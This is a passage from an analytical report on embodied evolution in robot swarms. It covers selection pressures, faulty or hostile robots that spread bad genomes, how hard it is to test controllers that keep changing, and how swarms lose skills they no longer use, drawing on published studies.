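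The shape of the shell also mattered. One shell made robots slide along an obstacle, and the other made them push into it. Both performed about equally well in the learning experiment. In longer simulations, which the researchers could not match with real robots, the share of robots in the light stayed at about 40 per cent in the sliding swarms but reached about 55 per cent in the pushing swarms. The sliding robots blocked the edge of the spot and left space inside it. Changing the shell before deployment fixed this problem, which learning about brightness could not have done.

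Bigger experiments are becoming cheaper. *Pobogot* (Loi, Macabre and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pogobot, an open-source robot about 6 centimetres across that costs about 250 euros, so 200 of them would cost about 50,000 euros. Researchers at two Paris institutions use more than 200 Pogobots daily, partly to study social learning and evolution. The robots communicate by infrared in four directions, and researchers can add walls that broadcast their presence and movable objects for the robots to push. These additions would allow more varied tasks than finding a light. The paper doesn't report results from any learning experiment.

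### How long a swarm needs to make up for learning

In their 2018 review, Bredeche and colleagues report that embodied evolution beat other evolutionary methods in some settings, such as surveillance with drones, and that it found good solutions especially quickly. It could still do worse than a well-designed fixed controller. Bredeche and colleagues also note that the tasks were simple and that researchers had not sufficiently examined adaptation to change.

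Even if the evolving swarm eventually does better, it has to make up for the time it spent learning. In this invented example, the yard's fixed swarm collects a steady number of objects per hour. The evolving swarm improves at a constant rate for two hours and then stays level.

| Situation | Fixed swarm | Evolving swarm | When the evolving swarm catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed controller suits the yard | 100 an hour | From 0 to 110 an hour | After 11 hours |
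| Several motors weaken | 50 an hour | From 0 to 80 an hour | After 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Several motors weaken, and evolution starts from the fixed controller | 50 an hour | From 50 to 80 an hour | It is ahead from the start |

In the first row, the evolving swarm collects 110 objects in the first two hours, while the fixed swarm collects 200. After that, the evolving swarm collects only ten more objects an hour than the fixed one, so it needs nine more hours to make up the difference of 90. A swarm that works for a few hours at a time would never catch up. Fiorella, the imaginary gardener, would have this problem in every garden.

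The second row is much more favourable because the fixed controller has become bad. The case for evolving in the field therefore depends less on how good evolved controllers are than on how often and how badly fixed ones fail. None of the experiments on real robots measured this. Measuring it would mean leaving robots with fixed controllers in a changing place for days or weeks and recording how their performance fell. The 2002 runs lasted 140 minutes and the mEDEA runs at most 45.

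The third row combines both approaches. The swarm starts with a tested controller and evolves new ones only when something goes wrong. odNEAT would work this way if engineers loaded a tested controller into its robots. The row is too optimistic, because the swarm has to try new controllers to evaluate them, and some will be worse than the old one. If an operator can reach the robots, uploading a new controller designed for weak motors may be quicker still.

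### Language models and military swarms

None of these experiments used a language model to change controllers during operation. In principle, a language model could read a log of failures and rewrite a behaviour tree in one step, without hundreds of trials. Researchers would still have to check the new controller before a robot used it, and compare it with a fixed controller in the same way. Small robots such as Pogobots have far too little computing power to run a language model, so they would need a link to an outside computer, which a swarm on the seabed would often lack.

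The experiments also took place in laboratories, so they don't show whether any army has a swarm that evolves its controllers on board. Armies could instead change the software between missions, which the American rules on retesting favour, but rules alone don't show what armies do with the swarms they already have.

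## What evolution in the field selects for

Researchers in a laboratory can stop a run that goes wrong and change the settings. A swarm in the field may have nobody to do this, so it matters whether anyone can predict where its evolution will lead. The direction depends on selection pressure, meaning whatever makes some genomes spread more than others. The task score creates selection pressure, and so does how often a robot meets other robots, because a robot deletes its genome when it takes on a new one, and only the copies that reached other robots survive.

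Bredeche and colleagues contrast this with ordinary evolutionary algorithms, in which a controller's behaviour affects its chances of reproducing only through its score. Evolution in the field may make the robots better at their work or only at meeting each other.

### Working robots and loitering robots

Suppose half the yard's robots run a genome that searches the far corners for objects and meets a = 2 other robots per lifetime. The other half run a genome that loiters in the crowd by the gate, collects nothing and meets b = 6. Each robot picks its next genome at random from those it received, as in mEDEA. If p is the working genome's share of the swarm, its share one lifetime later is

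p' = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The numerator counts the copies of the working genome that robots hand over, and the denominator counts all the copies they hand over. With p = 0.5, the share is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 per cent. Over the next two lifetimes it falls to 10 per cent and then 3.6 per cent, which is less than one robot in a swarm of twenty. The formula leaves out mutation and chance, and it keeps a and b constant as the crowd grows.

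Choosing parents by score can reverse this, if the choice is strict enough. Suppose each robot draws a few genomes at random from the ones it received and keeps the one that collected most. This is the working genome's share:

| Lifetimes | Random choice | Best of two | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 44% | 68% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 89% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 30% | 99% |

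Taking the better of two genomes can at most double a genome's chances, which doesn't make up for meeting a third as many robots.

Simulations show a similar pattern. *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (Fernández Pérez, Boumaza and Charpillet, 2014) tests mEDEA with four ways of choosing parents by score. Even weak selection quickly produced good performance, but stronger selection did better, especially on a foraging task. *Improving Survivability in Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms through Explicit Relative Fitness* (Hart, Steyven and Paechter, 2015) selects for energy instead of task performance. Taking the better of two genomes gave about the same result as choosing at random, while always taking the best one left the swarm with more energy and more active robots.

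### When the task shortens a robot's life

A task can also reduce a robot's chances of passing on its genome. *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, 2015) simulated 100 robots running MONEE, the algorithm that leaves survival to the environment and picks parents by task score. The robots earned credit for collecting poisonous pucks, each of which cut the collecting robot's remaining lifetime by a fixed percentage, set at 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50.

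The robots evolved to avoid the poisonous pucks when the eggs selected parents at random, but kept collecting them when the eggs selected parents by the number of pucks they had collected. With penalties of up to 20 per cent, they picked up pucks almost as fast, per step of active life, as robots whose pucks were harmless. The rate fell noticeably only at 50 per cent, and even then they collected many more pucks than robots that had no task and whose pucks were harmless.

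This surprised Haasdijk, since a robot with a short life spreads its genome to fewer eggs. To explain it, he measured selection pressure with Kendall's τ (tau), a correlation that compares robots in pairs. It is 1 if the robot that collected more pucks always leaves more offspring, and 0 if there is no connection. Without a task, he correlated distance driven with number of offspring, because robots find eggs by moving around. That τ was only about 0.1. The τ for pucks was clearly higher at penalties up to 20 per cent, and still slightly higher at 50 per cent. Each egg chose the better of two genomes, which would be too weak a selection in the yard example. But Haasdijk's robots gained little from moving around, so selection for the task had less to overcome.

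Haasdijk concludes that even a small difference between two selection pressures can let one outweigh the other. This makes prediction difficult, because an engineer would have to estimate both pressures fairly accurately for a place nobody has studied.

His penalty was also milder than real damage. A simulated robot that shortened its life received a new controller sooner, and its body was undamaged. In the yard, a score that rewards clearing broken glass could spread a controller that drives over the glass, provided the tyres last long enough for the robot to pass on its genome, and the robot's next controller would then start with flat tyres.

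### The same energy, different behaviour

How food or fuel is distributed can change what evolves, even when the total amount is the same. In *Understanding Environmental Influence in an Open-Ended Evolutionary Algorithm*, Steyven, Hart and Paechter simulated up to 100 robots and varied how many energy tokens an arena held and how much energy each one gave. Below a certain level, the whole swarm died out within a few generations, because its random initial controllers mostly made the robots spin on the spot and there were too few tokens nearby to keep them going.

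These are two of the settings in which the robots gained about as much energy as they used, with 100 robots:

| | 200 tokens worth 1,150 each | 1,150 tokens worth 200 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy in the arena | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| Typical age of a robot when sampled | 667 steps | 1,059 steps |
| Time between genomes from new robots | 50 steps | 37 steps |
| Broadcasts per different genome received | 21 | 15 |

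With a few valuable tokens, robots kept meeting the same neighbours, possibly because they travelled in small groups toward the same places. With many low-value tokens, they met more strangers, which suggests they wandered at random. Steyven and colleagues ran each setting only five times, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a test yard with the right number of objects could still give a misleading result if its objects lay in a few heaps while those at the real site were scattered.

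The effects of small changes to the algorithm can also be hard to predict. Besides changing how robots chose parents, Hart and colleagues changed how often the robots broadcast. Each robot compared its energy balance with those of its neighbours. A robot at or below the local average stayed silent, one that was one standard deviation above it broadcast half the time, and one that was two standard deviations above it broadcast all the time. This produced more energy and more active robots than plain mEDEA, while varying the broadcasts at random did not. The researchers expected the method to save battery power on real robots as well, because robots with little energy would transmit less.

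In *The Cost of Communication*, Steyven, Hart and Paechter (2015) tested the new broadcasting rules on simulated robots that lost energy for every message they sent or received. The rules did slightly worse than plain mEDEA, although they had helped in another simulated arena. Weak robots saved energy by staying silent, so they could survive without getting better at finding food, while strong robots spent energy on broadcasts. The experiment also had only 75 food tokens, down from 800, so the energy used for messages may not explain the whole reversal. Three years later, *An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms* (Steyven, Hart and Paechter, 2018) still described the environment's effect on learning as poorly understood.

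### Leaving food for others

Evolution without supervision can also produce good group behaviour that nobody programmed. Montanier and Bredeche, in *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, simulated 100 robots that lived on 800 food items. A robot could take up to 50 units of energy from an item, and its neural network decided how much. The item then vanished and grew back after a delay of

(energy taken / 50) × longest delay

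With a maximum delay of 200 steps, a food item that a robot emptied came back after 200 steps, and one from which it took 10 units came back after 40. Robots that took more from each item therefore left less food for everyone, and a swarm of them could starve. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which each individual gains by taking more of a shared resource until it runs out.

The robots ran mEDEA, so nothing rewarded them for restraint. Montanier and Bredeche tried 16 values for the longest delay before food grew back, from 25 to 400 steps, with 600 runs for each. When food grew back quickly, most robots took everything they could. When the longest delay was about 100 steps or more, they evolved to leave some energy behind even when their batteries had room for it.

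Biologists explain such sacrifices with Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping others can spread if

C / B < r

where C is what the helper loses, B is what the others gain and r is how closely related they are. If a robot gives up 10 units and its neighbours gain 30 as a result, restraint can spread when r is above one third. Robots that exchange genomes over a short range often have relatives nearby, so the food that one leaves may feed another robot with the same genome.

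Because of relatedness, Montanier and Bredeche also expected robots that share more to stay closer together. In *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion*, they tested this by forcing robots to leave either 5 or 40 of the 50 units in every item. In harsh conditions, the more generous robots spread out further, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers then put the evolved controllers into the same mild environment and switched off selection, to remove other influences such as the amount of food available. They report a strong link between sharing and dispersion that agrees with biological theory, but that other interactions in a swarm can hide. An engineer who relied on the theory alone would therefore have wrongly predicted how far the robots would spread in harsh conditions.

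They also found that strategies able to cope with many conditions often survived less well in any particular one than more specialised strategies did. So a swarm that evolves in a stable environment may become efficient there but less able to handle change.

### Swarms that die out and rules that backfire

Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026), in *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution via Spatial Mating*, simulated four-legged robots that had to walk to each other to reproduce. Offspring were additional robots, so the population could grow or shrink. It started at 30, and a run ended early if it reached zero or 100. In one set of experiments, robots could mate only inside circular zones 4 metres across in a 25-metre square, and each mating cost energy. A robot whose energy ran out died. The number of zones largely decided the outcome:

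| Zones | Runs that died out | Runs that reached 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 94% | 6% |
| 13 | 81% | 19% |
| 15 | 45% | 55% |
| 17 | 15% | 85% |

The two outcomes are equally likely at about 14.7 zones. An engineer could predict what happens with 9 zones, but with 15 zones could only give the odds. The number of robots in a real swarm can't explode in this way, because genomes don't build robots. A real swarm can still die out, because robots without a genome stand still.

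The researchers then tried to stabilise the population by making robots in crowded places more likely to die. Nearly all the runs lasted the full 100 generations, but the robots became worse at walking. Good walkers died because they reached the mating zones and crowded together, while poor walkers survived because they never got there. A safety rule in the yard that shut down any robot that stayed in a crowd too long could have the same effect. If objects tended to lie in heaps, the rule would remove the robots that were best at finding them.

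In contrast, the population stayed stable when the program kept the robots with the best scores. In that experiment, robots that mated with their nearest neighbour achieved a best score 4.9 per cent higher than randomly paired robots, but each group had only ten runs, and Peterson and colleagues say the difference may be due to chance. Keeping the best scorers also requires something that compares scores across the whole population, and a decentralised swarm has no such component.

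They suggest limiting how often successful robots reproduce, instead of removing them. In the yard, a limit of two transmissions per lifetime would make a and b both equal to 2, so the loiterers would lose their advantage. But selection would not remove the loiterers unless the robots also chose controllers by score.

### Scores that robots give themselves

Choosing controllers by score only works if the scores are accurate. In the generic loop, some controllers start in better places than others, but luck affects scores even when the starting places are equally good. Suppose one controller collects 5 objects in ten minutes on average and another collects 4, and the objects turn up at random times. The worse controller scores higher about 31 per cent of the time, and they tie about 13 per cent of the time. If each ran for an hour, the worse one would still score higher almost one time in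 five, and the yard's swarm would try only 20 new controllers an hour instead of 120.

Good controllers can still win in the long run because similar genomes run on several robots at once, so lucky and unlucky starts partly cancel out across the swarm. This averaging does not correct a score that rewards the wrong thing.

Suppose the yard has a heap of objects by the gate, where five robots can work without getting in each other's way. Together they collect 60 objects an hour, and adding more robots there doesn't raise that total. A robot that searches the rest of the yard collects 4 an hour. The swarm collects the most with five robots at the heap and fifteen elsewhere, a total of 60 + 15 × 4 = 120 an hour. But then each robot at the heap scores 12 and each of the others scores 4, so the others copy the robots at the heap. Copying stops raising a robot's score only when 15 robots are there,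 each scoring 60/15 = 4. The swarm then collects 60 + 5 × 4 = 80 an hour, a third less than the maximum, and no robot can raise its own score by changing its behaviour.

Cazenille and colleagues use the Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing alone, to explain their warning about mismatched scores. Evolution is still working in this state, because it has found what the score rewards.

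Giving every robot the swarm's total as its score would remove the conflict, but a robot that did nothing would score as well as one that worked hard. A better score is the swarm's total minus what the total would have been without that robot. In the crowded yard, removing one of the 15 robots at the heap leaves the total at 80, so that robot scores 0, while a robot elsewhere scores 4. Copying controllers by this score would move robots away from the heap until only five were left.

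Robots in the yard can't replay a situation to calculate this score, though. Bredeche and colleagues suggest calculating it in a simulator or a controlled arena and using the results to choose which controllers to deploy. Cazenille and colleagues describe how robots in the field could use shared data to simulate the swarm without a particular robot, but this again requires a good simulator. They also warn that if the robots' signals evolve too, competition can make the signals worse, because a robot may do better than its rivals by sharing less information.

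Relatedness between neighbouring robots may partly solve the problem. If neighbours carry nearly the same genome, a genome that makes its robot stand aside can spread through the relatives that benefit, as with the food items. Cazenille and colleagues think high relatedness can partly compensate for a badly matched score. But a swarm of near-copies has less variety for evolution to work on when conditions change.

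### Predicting evolution with mathematics

A supporter of evolving swarms can reply that biologists face the same difficulties and still make useful predictions. Bredeche and colleagues recommend borrowing biologists' tools, partly because evolution in a working swarm directly changes how the robots behave. Population genetics can separate selection from random drift in a small population, and a family tree of genomes shows which lines survived.

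Physicists have started to build a theory for robots in particular. Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, describe a large population of simple robots that copy from each other. Each robot has a policy (the adjustable numbers in its controller) and a memory, which is a running average of how it has been doing. The memory M follows

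dM/dt = λ(G − M) + noise

where G is the robot's latest observation and λ (lambda) sets how quickly old observations fade. The robot works out a reward R from its memory. When robots i and n meet, i becomes the teacher with probability

½ (1 + tanh[α(Rᵢ − Rₙ)])

and otherwise n does. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so equal rewards give each robot an even chance. The number α (alpha) sets how strict the comparison is. If robot i's reward is 0.5 higher, it teaches 73 per cent of the time when α is 1 and 99 per cent of the time when α is 5. The student copies the teacher's policy and memory. Small random changes, like mutations, keep some variety in the swarm.

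Tracking thousands of robots individually would be impractical, so Jung and colleagues derive an equation for how policies are distributed across the swarm. They show that this distribution changes according to a single function, the effective reward, which combines the designer's reward with the way the robots move and remember. If the memories and policies follow bell curves, the equations give the average policy and its spread at any time, and the results agree well with simulations of the individual robots. The theory also describes how variety among the robots and random variation in their rewards affect learning. They relate their theory to the replicator equation, a standard model in biology. The formula for the working and loitering genomes is a simple form of that equation.

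The theory could help a designer choose how strict the comparison should be or how long the robots should remember. But Jung and colleagues assume that the robots are spread evenly in space, so their model doesn't represent robots crowding by the gate or a genome spreading because its carriers loiter there. They leave location-dependent sensing to later work. They also ignore collisions, and say that including them is probably a necessary next step. In the longer Morphobot simulations, the shape of the shell changed how many robots reached the light. The policies in Jung and colleagues' examples have one or two parameters, while those of Bredeche and Fontbonne's foraging robots had 98.

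Bredeche and colleagues also warn that results from abstract models may not carry over to realistic settings. Even a perfect equation would need numbers that nobody has before deployment. An engineer can calculate what happens to the working and loitering genomes because the example supplies both behaviours and how often each robot meets others. In the field, the most important genome may produce a behaviour that nobody included in the model.

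### Faulty and hostile robots

So far, every robot has reported its score correctly, but a faulty robot might not. Suppose robot 15 has a sensor that counts each object a hundred times. Its genome turns it away from objects, but it bumps into one by accident and reports a score of 100. Robots that always choose the genome with the highest score will copy this one whenever they receive it. Strict selection protects the swarm against loiterers, but it makes this fault more harmful. A hostile robot could also spread a bad genome deliberately. For example, an enemy who captured one of the army's drones could make it broadcast an excellent score with a genome that makes the other drones fly in circles.

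In MONEE, eggs rely on the credits that senders report, so a faulty robot that overcounts its credits can spread a bad genome. The damage is limited as long as the robots that adopt this genome count correctly, because they report low scores and others stop copying from them. But the faulty robot keeps transmitting, so it can pass the genome to the same robots again in every lifetime.

Copying the memory as well, as in the model by Jung and colleagues, would make things worse. A student would copy the false score along with the bad policy and could teach others before its own observations corrected the score. If memories decayed exponentially with a time constant of ten minutes, the false part would take about 23 minutes to shrink to a tenth of its original size, and a robot might meet seven others in that time.

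mEDEA has no scores to falsify, but a robot can still gain an advantage by transmitting more often or over a longer range. If a faulty radio reached every robot in the yard, its genome would be in every list.

Engineers could use several defences, and each has a cost or a gap:

- A checksum, a number calculated from the genome and sent with it, shows the receiver whether radio interference has altered the message. It doesn't detect a bad genome that arrives intact.
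- A digital signature shows that a message came from a member of the swarm. This keeps strangers out, but a captured drone still has its key, and a faulty robot signs its wrong scores like any others.
- Robots can reject impossible scores. If a robot can't collect more than 30 objects in ten minutes, a report of 100 must be wrong, but a hostile robot could report 29.
- A limit of one genome per sender per lifetime stops a robot from flooding its neighbours' lists. It requires reliable identities, or one robot could pose as many.
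- Robots can ignore reported scores and test each genome themselves. Testing three genomes for ten minutes each would take half an hour, and a harmful genome could do damage during its trial unless the robot tested it in simulation first.
- Robots can adopt a genome only after several others have reported good results with it. This also delays useful new genomes, which always start on a single robot.

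A run-time safety filter outside the genome adds protection even when the bad genome goes undetected. It could keep a robot carrying that genome from hitting anyone, but the robot might still drive away from every object in the yard all day.

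## How much earlier tests are worth once controllers have changed

If a swarm can evolve behavior its designers did not expect, tests run before deployment may be poor evidence of what the robots do a few hours later. The tests' remaining value depends partly on how much they originally showed.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a controller breaks a safety rule with probability p in any one trial, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see n clean trials can reject any value of p that would have made this result very unlikely. At 95 per cent confidence, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5 per cent, so the largest value they can't reject satisfies

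(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 100. Claiming a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but testers can't establish that from these trials.

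Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that an observer with no earlier opinion of a system should, after t₀ hours without failure, put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). On that evidence alone, a controller that has run for ten minutes without failure has an even chance of lasting another ten. The robot in the yard discards the controller after those first ten minutes.

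### Testing every controller

Suppose the yard's owner expands the swarm from twenty robots to fifty and runs them for eight hours a day. Each robot replaces its controller every ten minutes, so the swarm uses 50 × 48 = 2,400 controllers a day. Testing one controller to a bound of one failure in 1,000 ten-minute trials takes 3,000 trials, or 500 hours. Testing all of them takes 1.2 million hours, or about 137 years. Fifty test robots working day and night would need almost three years to test the controllers from a single day.

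Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 trials for every controller would be a weak guarantee, because the swarm would still average 2.4 failures a day. For the whole swarm to fail on fewer than one day in 1,000, each controller would need a failure rate of about one in 2.4 million. Showing that a controller meets this rate would take 1.2 million hours, as much as the earlier calculation gave for all 2,400 together.

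The same arithmetic makes testing impractical even for much more stable software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait about ten billion hours on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. These figures assume a constant failure rate, but an evolving swarm's rate probably changes throughout the day. Butler and Finelli point out that when the rate changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment, which takes even more trials.

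### Testing the process instead of the controllers

Supporters of evolving swarms can reply that tests should target the evolutionary loop rather than the controllers it produces, because the loop doesn't change. Testers could give the swarm its starting genomes, let it evolve for eight hours, and count the run as a failure if any robot breaks a rule. After 3,000 clean runs, they could claim that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, without examining any of the controllers.

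This takes 3,000 eight-hour runs, or 24,000 hours, which is a fiftieth of the time. It also gives a more useful answer, because it covers the whole swarm with whatever mixture of controllers evolution produces. But one swarm doing one run a day would need more than eight years, so only simulation can provide that many runs. An Xpuck's graphics processor simulated about 23 minutes of a nine-robot swarm every second. At the same speed per robot, it would simulate 24,000 hours of a fifty-robot swarm in about four days.

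Littlewood and Strigini examined an older version of this argument, in which a product is trustworthy because the method that produced it has always worked. An observer with no earlier opinion who has seen n successes in n attempts should give the next attempt a probability of success of

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After eight successes, this is only 90 per cent. They concluded that such arguments support only modest claims, because developers rarely have a long record and each project differs from the last. An evolutionary loop can build a longer record, since a computer can run it thousands of times. It also runs the same code every time, whereas a software company's working methods vary.

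Test conditions still differ from operating conditions. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of operation, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Suppose that a delivery van parks in the yard on one day in 100, that the swarm always fails when a van is there, and that the simulator contains no vans. The swarm could pass all 3,000 simulated runs and still fail on one day in 100, which is ten times as often as the bound of one in 1,000 allows.

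The runs also have to be independent. If testers simulated only thirty yard layouts, with 100 runs on each, and the layout decided whether the swarm failed, the 3,000 runs would count as thirty tests. The bound on the failure probability would then be about one in ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines more generally whether reliability claims become too optimistic when assessors wrongly assume that tests are independent.

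Runs with real robots can expose a bad simulator but can't replace simulation. Ten runs take 80 hours and, if none fails, rule out only failure rates above about one in four. That would have been enough to catch the fire-exit problem in the cloakroom study, where Abeywickrama and colleagues saw the fire-exit rule broken in both simulation and reality, but not to confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000.

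An eight-hour run represents a working day only if the swarm starts every day from the same genomes. If it keeps the genomes it had evolved by the previous evening, day 30 is the last part of a 240-hour run, and the tests covered only the first eight hours. The owner could avoid this by resetting the robots each morning, but they would lose whatever they had learned. A swarm that spends a month on the seabed has to be tested in month-long runs, and the same processor would take about a year to simulate 3,000 of them, which total 2.16 million hours of operation.

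So a claim about the process needs to specify precisely what it covers. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that operational claims about language models identify the version, the conditions of use and the changes that should trigger a new assessment. For the yard, that would mean recording the loop's code and settings, the starting genomes, the number of robots, the length of a run and the range of sites. If an engineer raised the mutation rate, the 3,000 runs would have tested a process that the robots no longer use.

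### Can a new controller inherit its parent's test results?

Testing might take less work if the evidence for a controller also applied to its descendants. For example, if all fifty robots start with one thoroughly tested controller, its first descendants differ from it by a few small mutations, so perhaps most of the evidence still applies to them.

Engineers use the record of a trusted machine as evidence about a new version. Littlewood and Strigini describe the conditions for this: each version changes as little as possible, the effects of each part are simple and well understood, and each version stays in service long enough to build a convincing record. Evolution may meet the first condition, but an evolved neural network rarely meets the second, and a controller used for only ten minutes doesn't meet the third. They also warn that a small change to software can have a large effect,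 so there is no limit to how much harm a bad change can do.

Crossover can produce an unsafe controller from two tested parents without any mutation. Robot 7 has two numbers for a person on its left, and it turns away as long as the first is larger. If one parent has (0.9, 0.6) and the other has (0.5, 0.2), both turn away from people. A child that takes its first number from the second parent and its second from the first has (0.5, 0.6), so it turns toward them, even though each number came from a controller that passed. Limits that hold for every controller in a range, such as the certified intervals, would prevent this.

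Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much an old system's record is worth to its replacement. Their setting is one where the job and the surroundings stay the same, such as a new shutdown system for the same reactor. Suppose the old system fails with a known probability p_A each time it is needed, and an assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system is exactly as bad as the old one if the assessor is right, and fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The expected failure probability is then

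c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c

With p_A at one in 1,000 and 99 per cent confidence, this comes to 1.1 per cent, eleven times the old rate. At 90 per cent confidence it is about 10 per cent. The assessor's small doubt about the change affects the result far more than the old system's good record. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) makes the more general point that, with engineering data, uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information from the old system.

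A few tests of the new system help a great deal, however. This table gives the worst expected failure probability when the assessor is also only 99 per cent sure that the old system's rate was below one in 1,000:

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.51% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.10% |

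Running ten trials on each of the day's 2,400 controllers would take 4,000 hours instead of 1.2 million. That is still far too long to do during the day on real robots, though it could be done in a simulator. It is harder to justify 90 per cent confidence that a child controller collides no more often than its parent. A programmer who repairs a known fault has a reason to think the new version is better, but a mutation is random, and if the score ignores collisions, nobody has grounds for that confidence.

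Confidence from earlier tests also falls with each generation. If each replacement has an independent 99 per cent chance of being no worse than the controller before it, the chance that none of 48 replacements made things worse is 0.99⁴⁸, or about 62 per cent. If only the first controller was tested, the worst-case expected failure probability after those 48 replacements is about 38 per cent. This figure is pessimistic because a later mutation might repair earlier damage, but an assessor couldn't count on that happening.

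Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one is too optimistic if they start from their opinion of the old system and update it with tests of the new one. This method looks cautious, but the change may have replaced obvious faults, which tests would soon reveal, with rarer ones that tests are likely to miss. In one of their examples, the worst expected failure rate after 100,000 tests without a failure is 2.6 in 100,000, while reusing the old opinion would give about 0.9 in 100,000.

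### Swarms that run a mixture of controllers

Inheritance only relates one controller to its parent, but the owner wants to know how the whole swarm will behave. If engineers tested fifty copies of one controller together, their result applies only to a swarm of fifty copies. After the first replacement, the yard has 49 robots with the tested controller and one with a new controller. The new robot may block a gap that the others were using, even though each controller might pass every test in a swarm made up only of its own copies.

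The number of possible mixtures grows quickly with the number of controllers. If the robots are otherwise identical, fifty of them can divide between two controllers in 51 ways, including the two in which every robot runs the same controller. With three controllers there are 1,326 ways, and with ten there are about 12.6 billion. Testing even the 51 for 3,000 ten-minute trials each would take 25,500 hours. Whole-run tests avoid having to test every mixture because they sample only those that arise, but they provide very little data on each one.

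Engineers who deliberately update a swarm's code try to keep its robots from running different versions. *Over-the-Air Updates for Robotic Swarms* describes a tool that sends new code to robots without interrupting their mission, and uses a consensus mechanism so that all of them run the same version at any given time. The researchers simulated it with thousands of robots. Their project page, *OTA Updates for Robotic Swarms*, contrasts it with an earlier system for fifty fixed-wing drones, which were loaded with several programs before take-off. An operator chose among the programs during flight, but the drones had no way to agree on which one was current.

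An evolving swarm could use the same idea. The robots could evolve candidates in simulation, agree on one every hour, and switch together. The day would then produce eight controllers instead of 2,400, and testing them would take 4,000 hours of trials. However, the swarm would try only one new controller an hour on real robots.

### Swarms that lose skills they had

Using a parent controller's test results as evidence about its descendants assumes that the descendants can still do what the parent could. Leuzzi, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms*, tested something close to this assumption in simulation, using a central evolutionary algorithm instead of embodied evolution.

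Five simulated robots, all running the same controller, worked in an arena five metres square with twenty boxes, half of them in the target colour. The swarm earned one point for picking up a target box and two for delivering it, and lost one for picking up a wrong-coloured one. NEAT, an algorithm that grows neural networks and is the basis of odNEAT, evolved a population of 300 controllers and scored each by its average over ten trials of 50 simulated seconds. The target was red for 200 generations, green for the next 200, and then red again. The results are averages over five runs of the experiment.

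At the end of the first red period, the best controller scored 24.5. These are the scores after 200 generations of collecting green boxes:

| Controller | Score on green | Score on red |
|---|---|---|
| The best on green | 32.4 | 2.1 |
| Whichever of the 300 was best on red | Not reported | 14.6 |
| The best on green, with a penalty for genetic change | 21.4 | 15.4 |
| The same, with the penalty tuned separately for each run | 28.5 | 19.5 |

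The best controller for the new task scored more than 90 per cent lower on the old one than its ancestors had. Yet some controller among the 300 always kept part of the skill, and the population also kept earlier skills when Leuzzi and colleagues extended the sequence to four colours. They attribute this to the variety that NEAT preserves. The loss was about the same with 100 controllers as with 300, and it was small with fifteen only because the swarm had never learned the first task well.

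The penalty in the last two rows is a form of regularisation, which discourages a learning system from moving too far from a reference. The algorithm subtracted from each controller's score a multiple of its genetic distance from the best red controller, which includes differences in the network's layout and numerical weights. Using the same penalty strength in every run preserved much of the old skill but reduced performance on green by a third. Tuning the strength for each run cut that loss to about 12 per cent. A stronger penalty stopped the swarm from learning green at all. The tuned results are probably better than a swarm would achieve in the field, where it gets only one attempt, because the researchers chose each strength after seeing how that run turned out.

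When red returned, the population regained its earlier score within fifty generations. Fifty generations are quick to simulate, but in real time each one takes 300 × 10 × 50 seconds, or nearly 42 hours, so all fifty would take about 87 days.

Embodied evolution would probably retain fewer old skills than the algorithm in Leuzzi and colleagues' experiment, which kept 300 controllers whether or not any swarm was using them. In the yard, each robot runs its own controller, so a skill may survive in only one robot in fifty. Unlike mEDEA, odNEAT keeps old genomes, which may preserve some of these skills. But a stored controller is useful only if a person or something on the robot can find it. Leuzzi and colleagues found theirs by testing all 300 on the old task.

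### Repeating the old tests

Because an evolving swarm can forget skills it isn't using, the tests that matter most after it has evolved are those of skills it hasn't needed recently. Suppose the yard's robots pass a test of avoiding people in March, and then nobody enters the yard until June. During those months, selection doesn't favour robots that avoid people, so mutations that damage this skill can spread, and they spread faster if they also improve collecting. By June the swarm may collect more objects than ever but drive into the first visitor. Watching it work would not have revealed the problem, because the robots had nobody to avoid.

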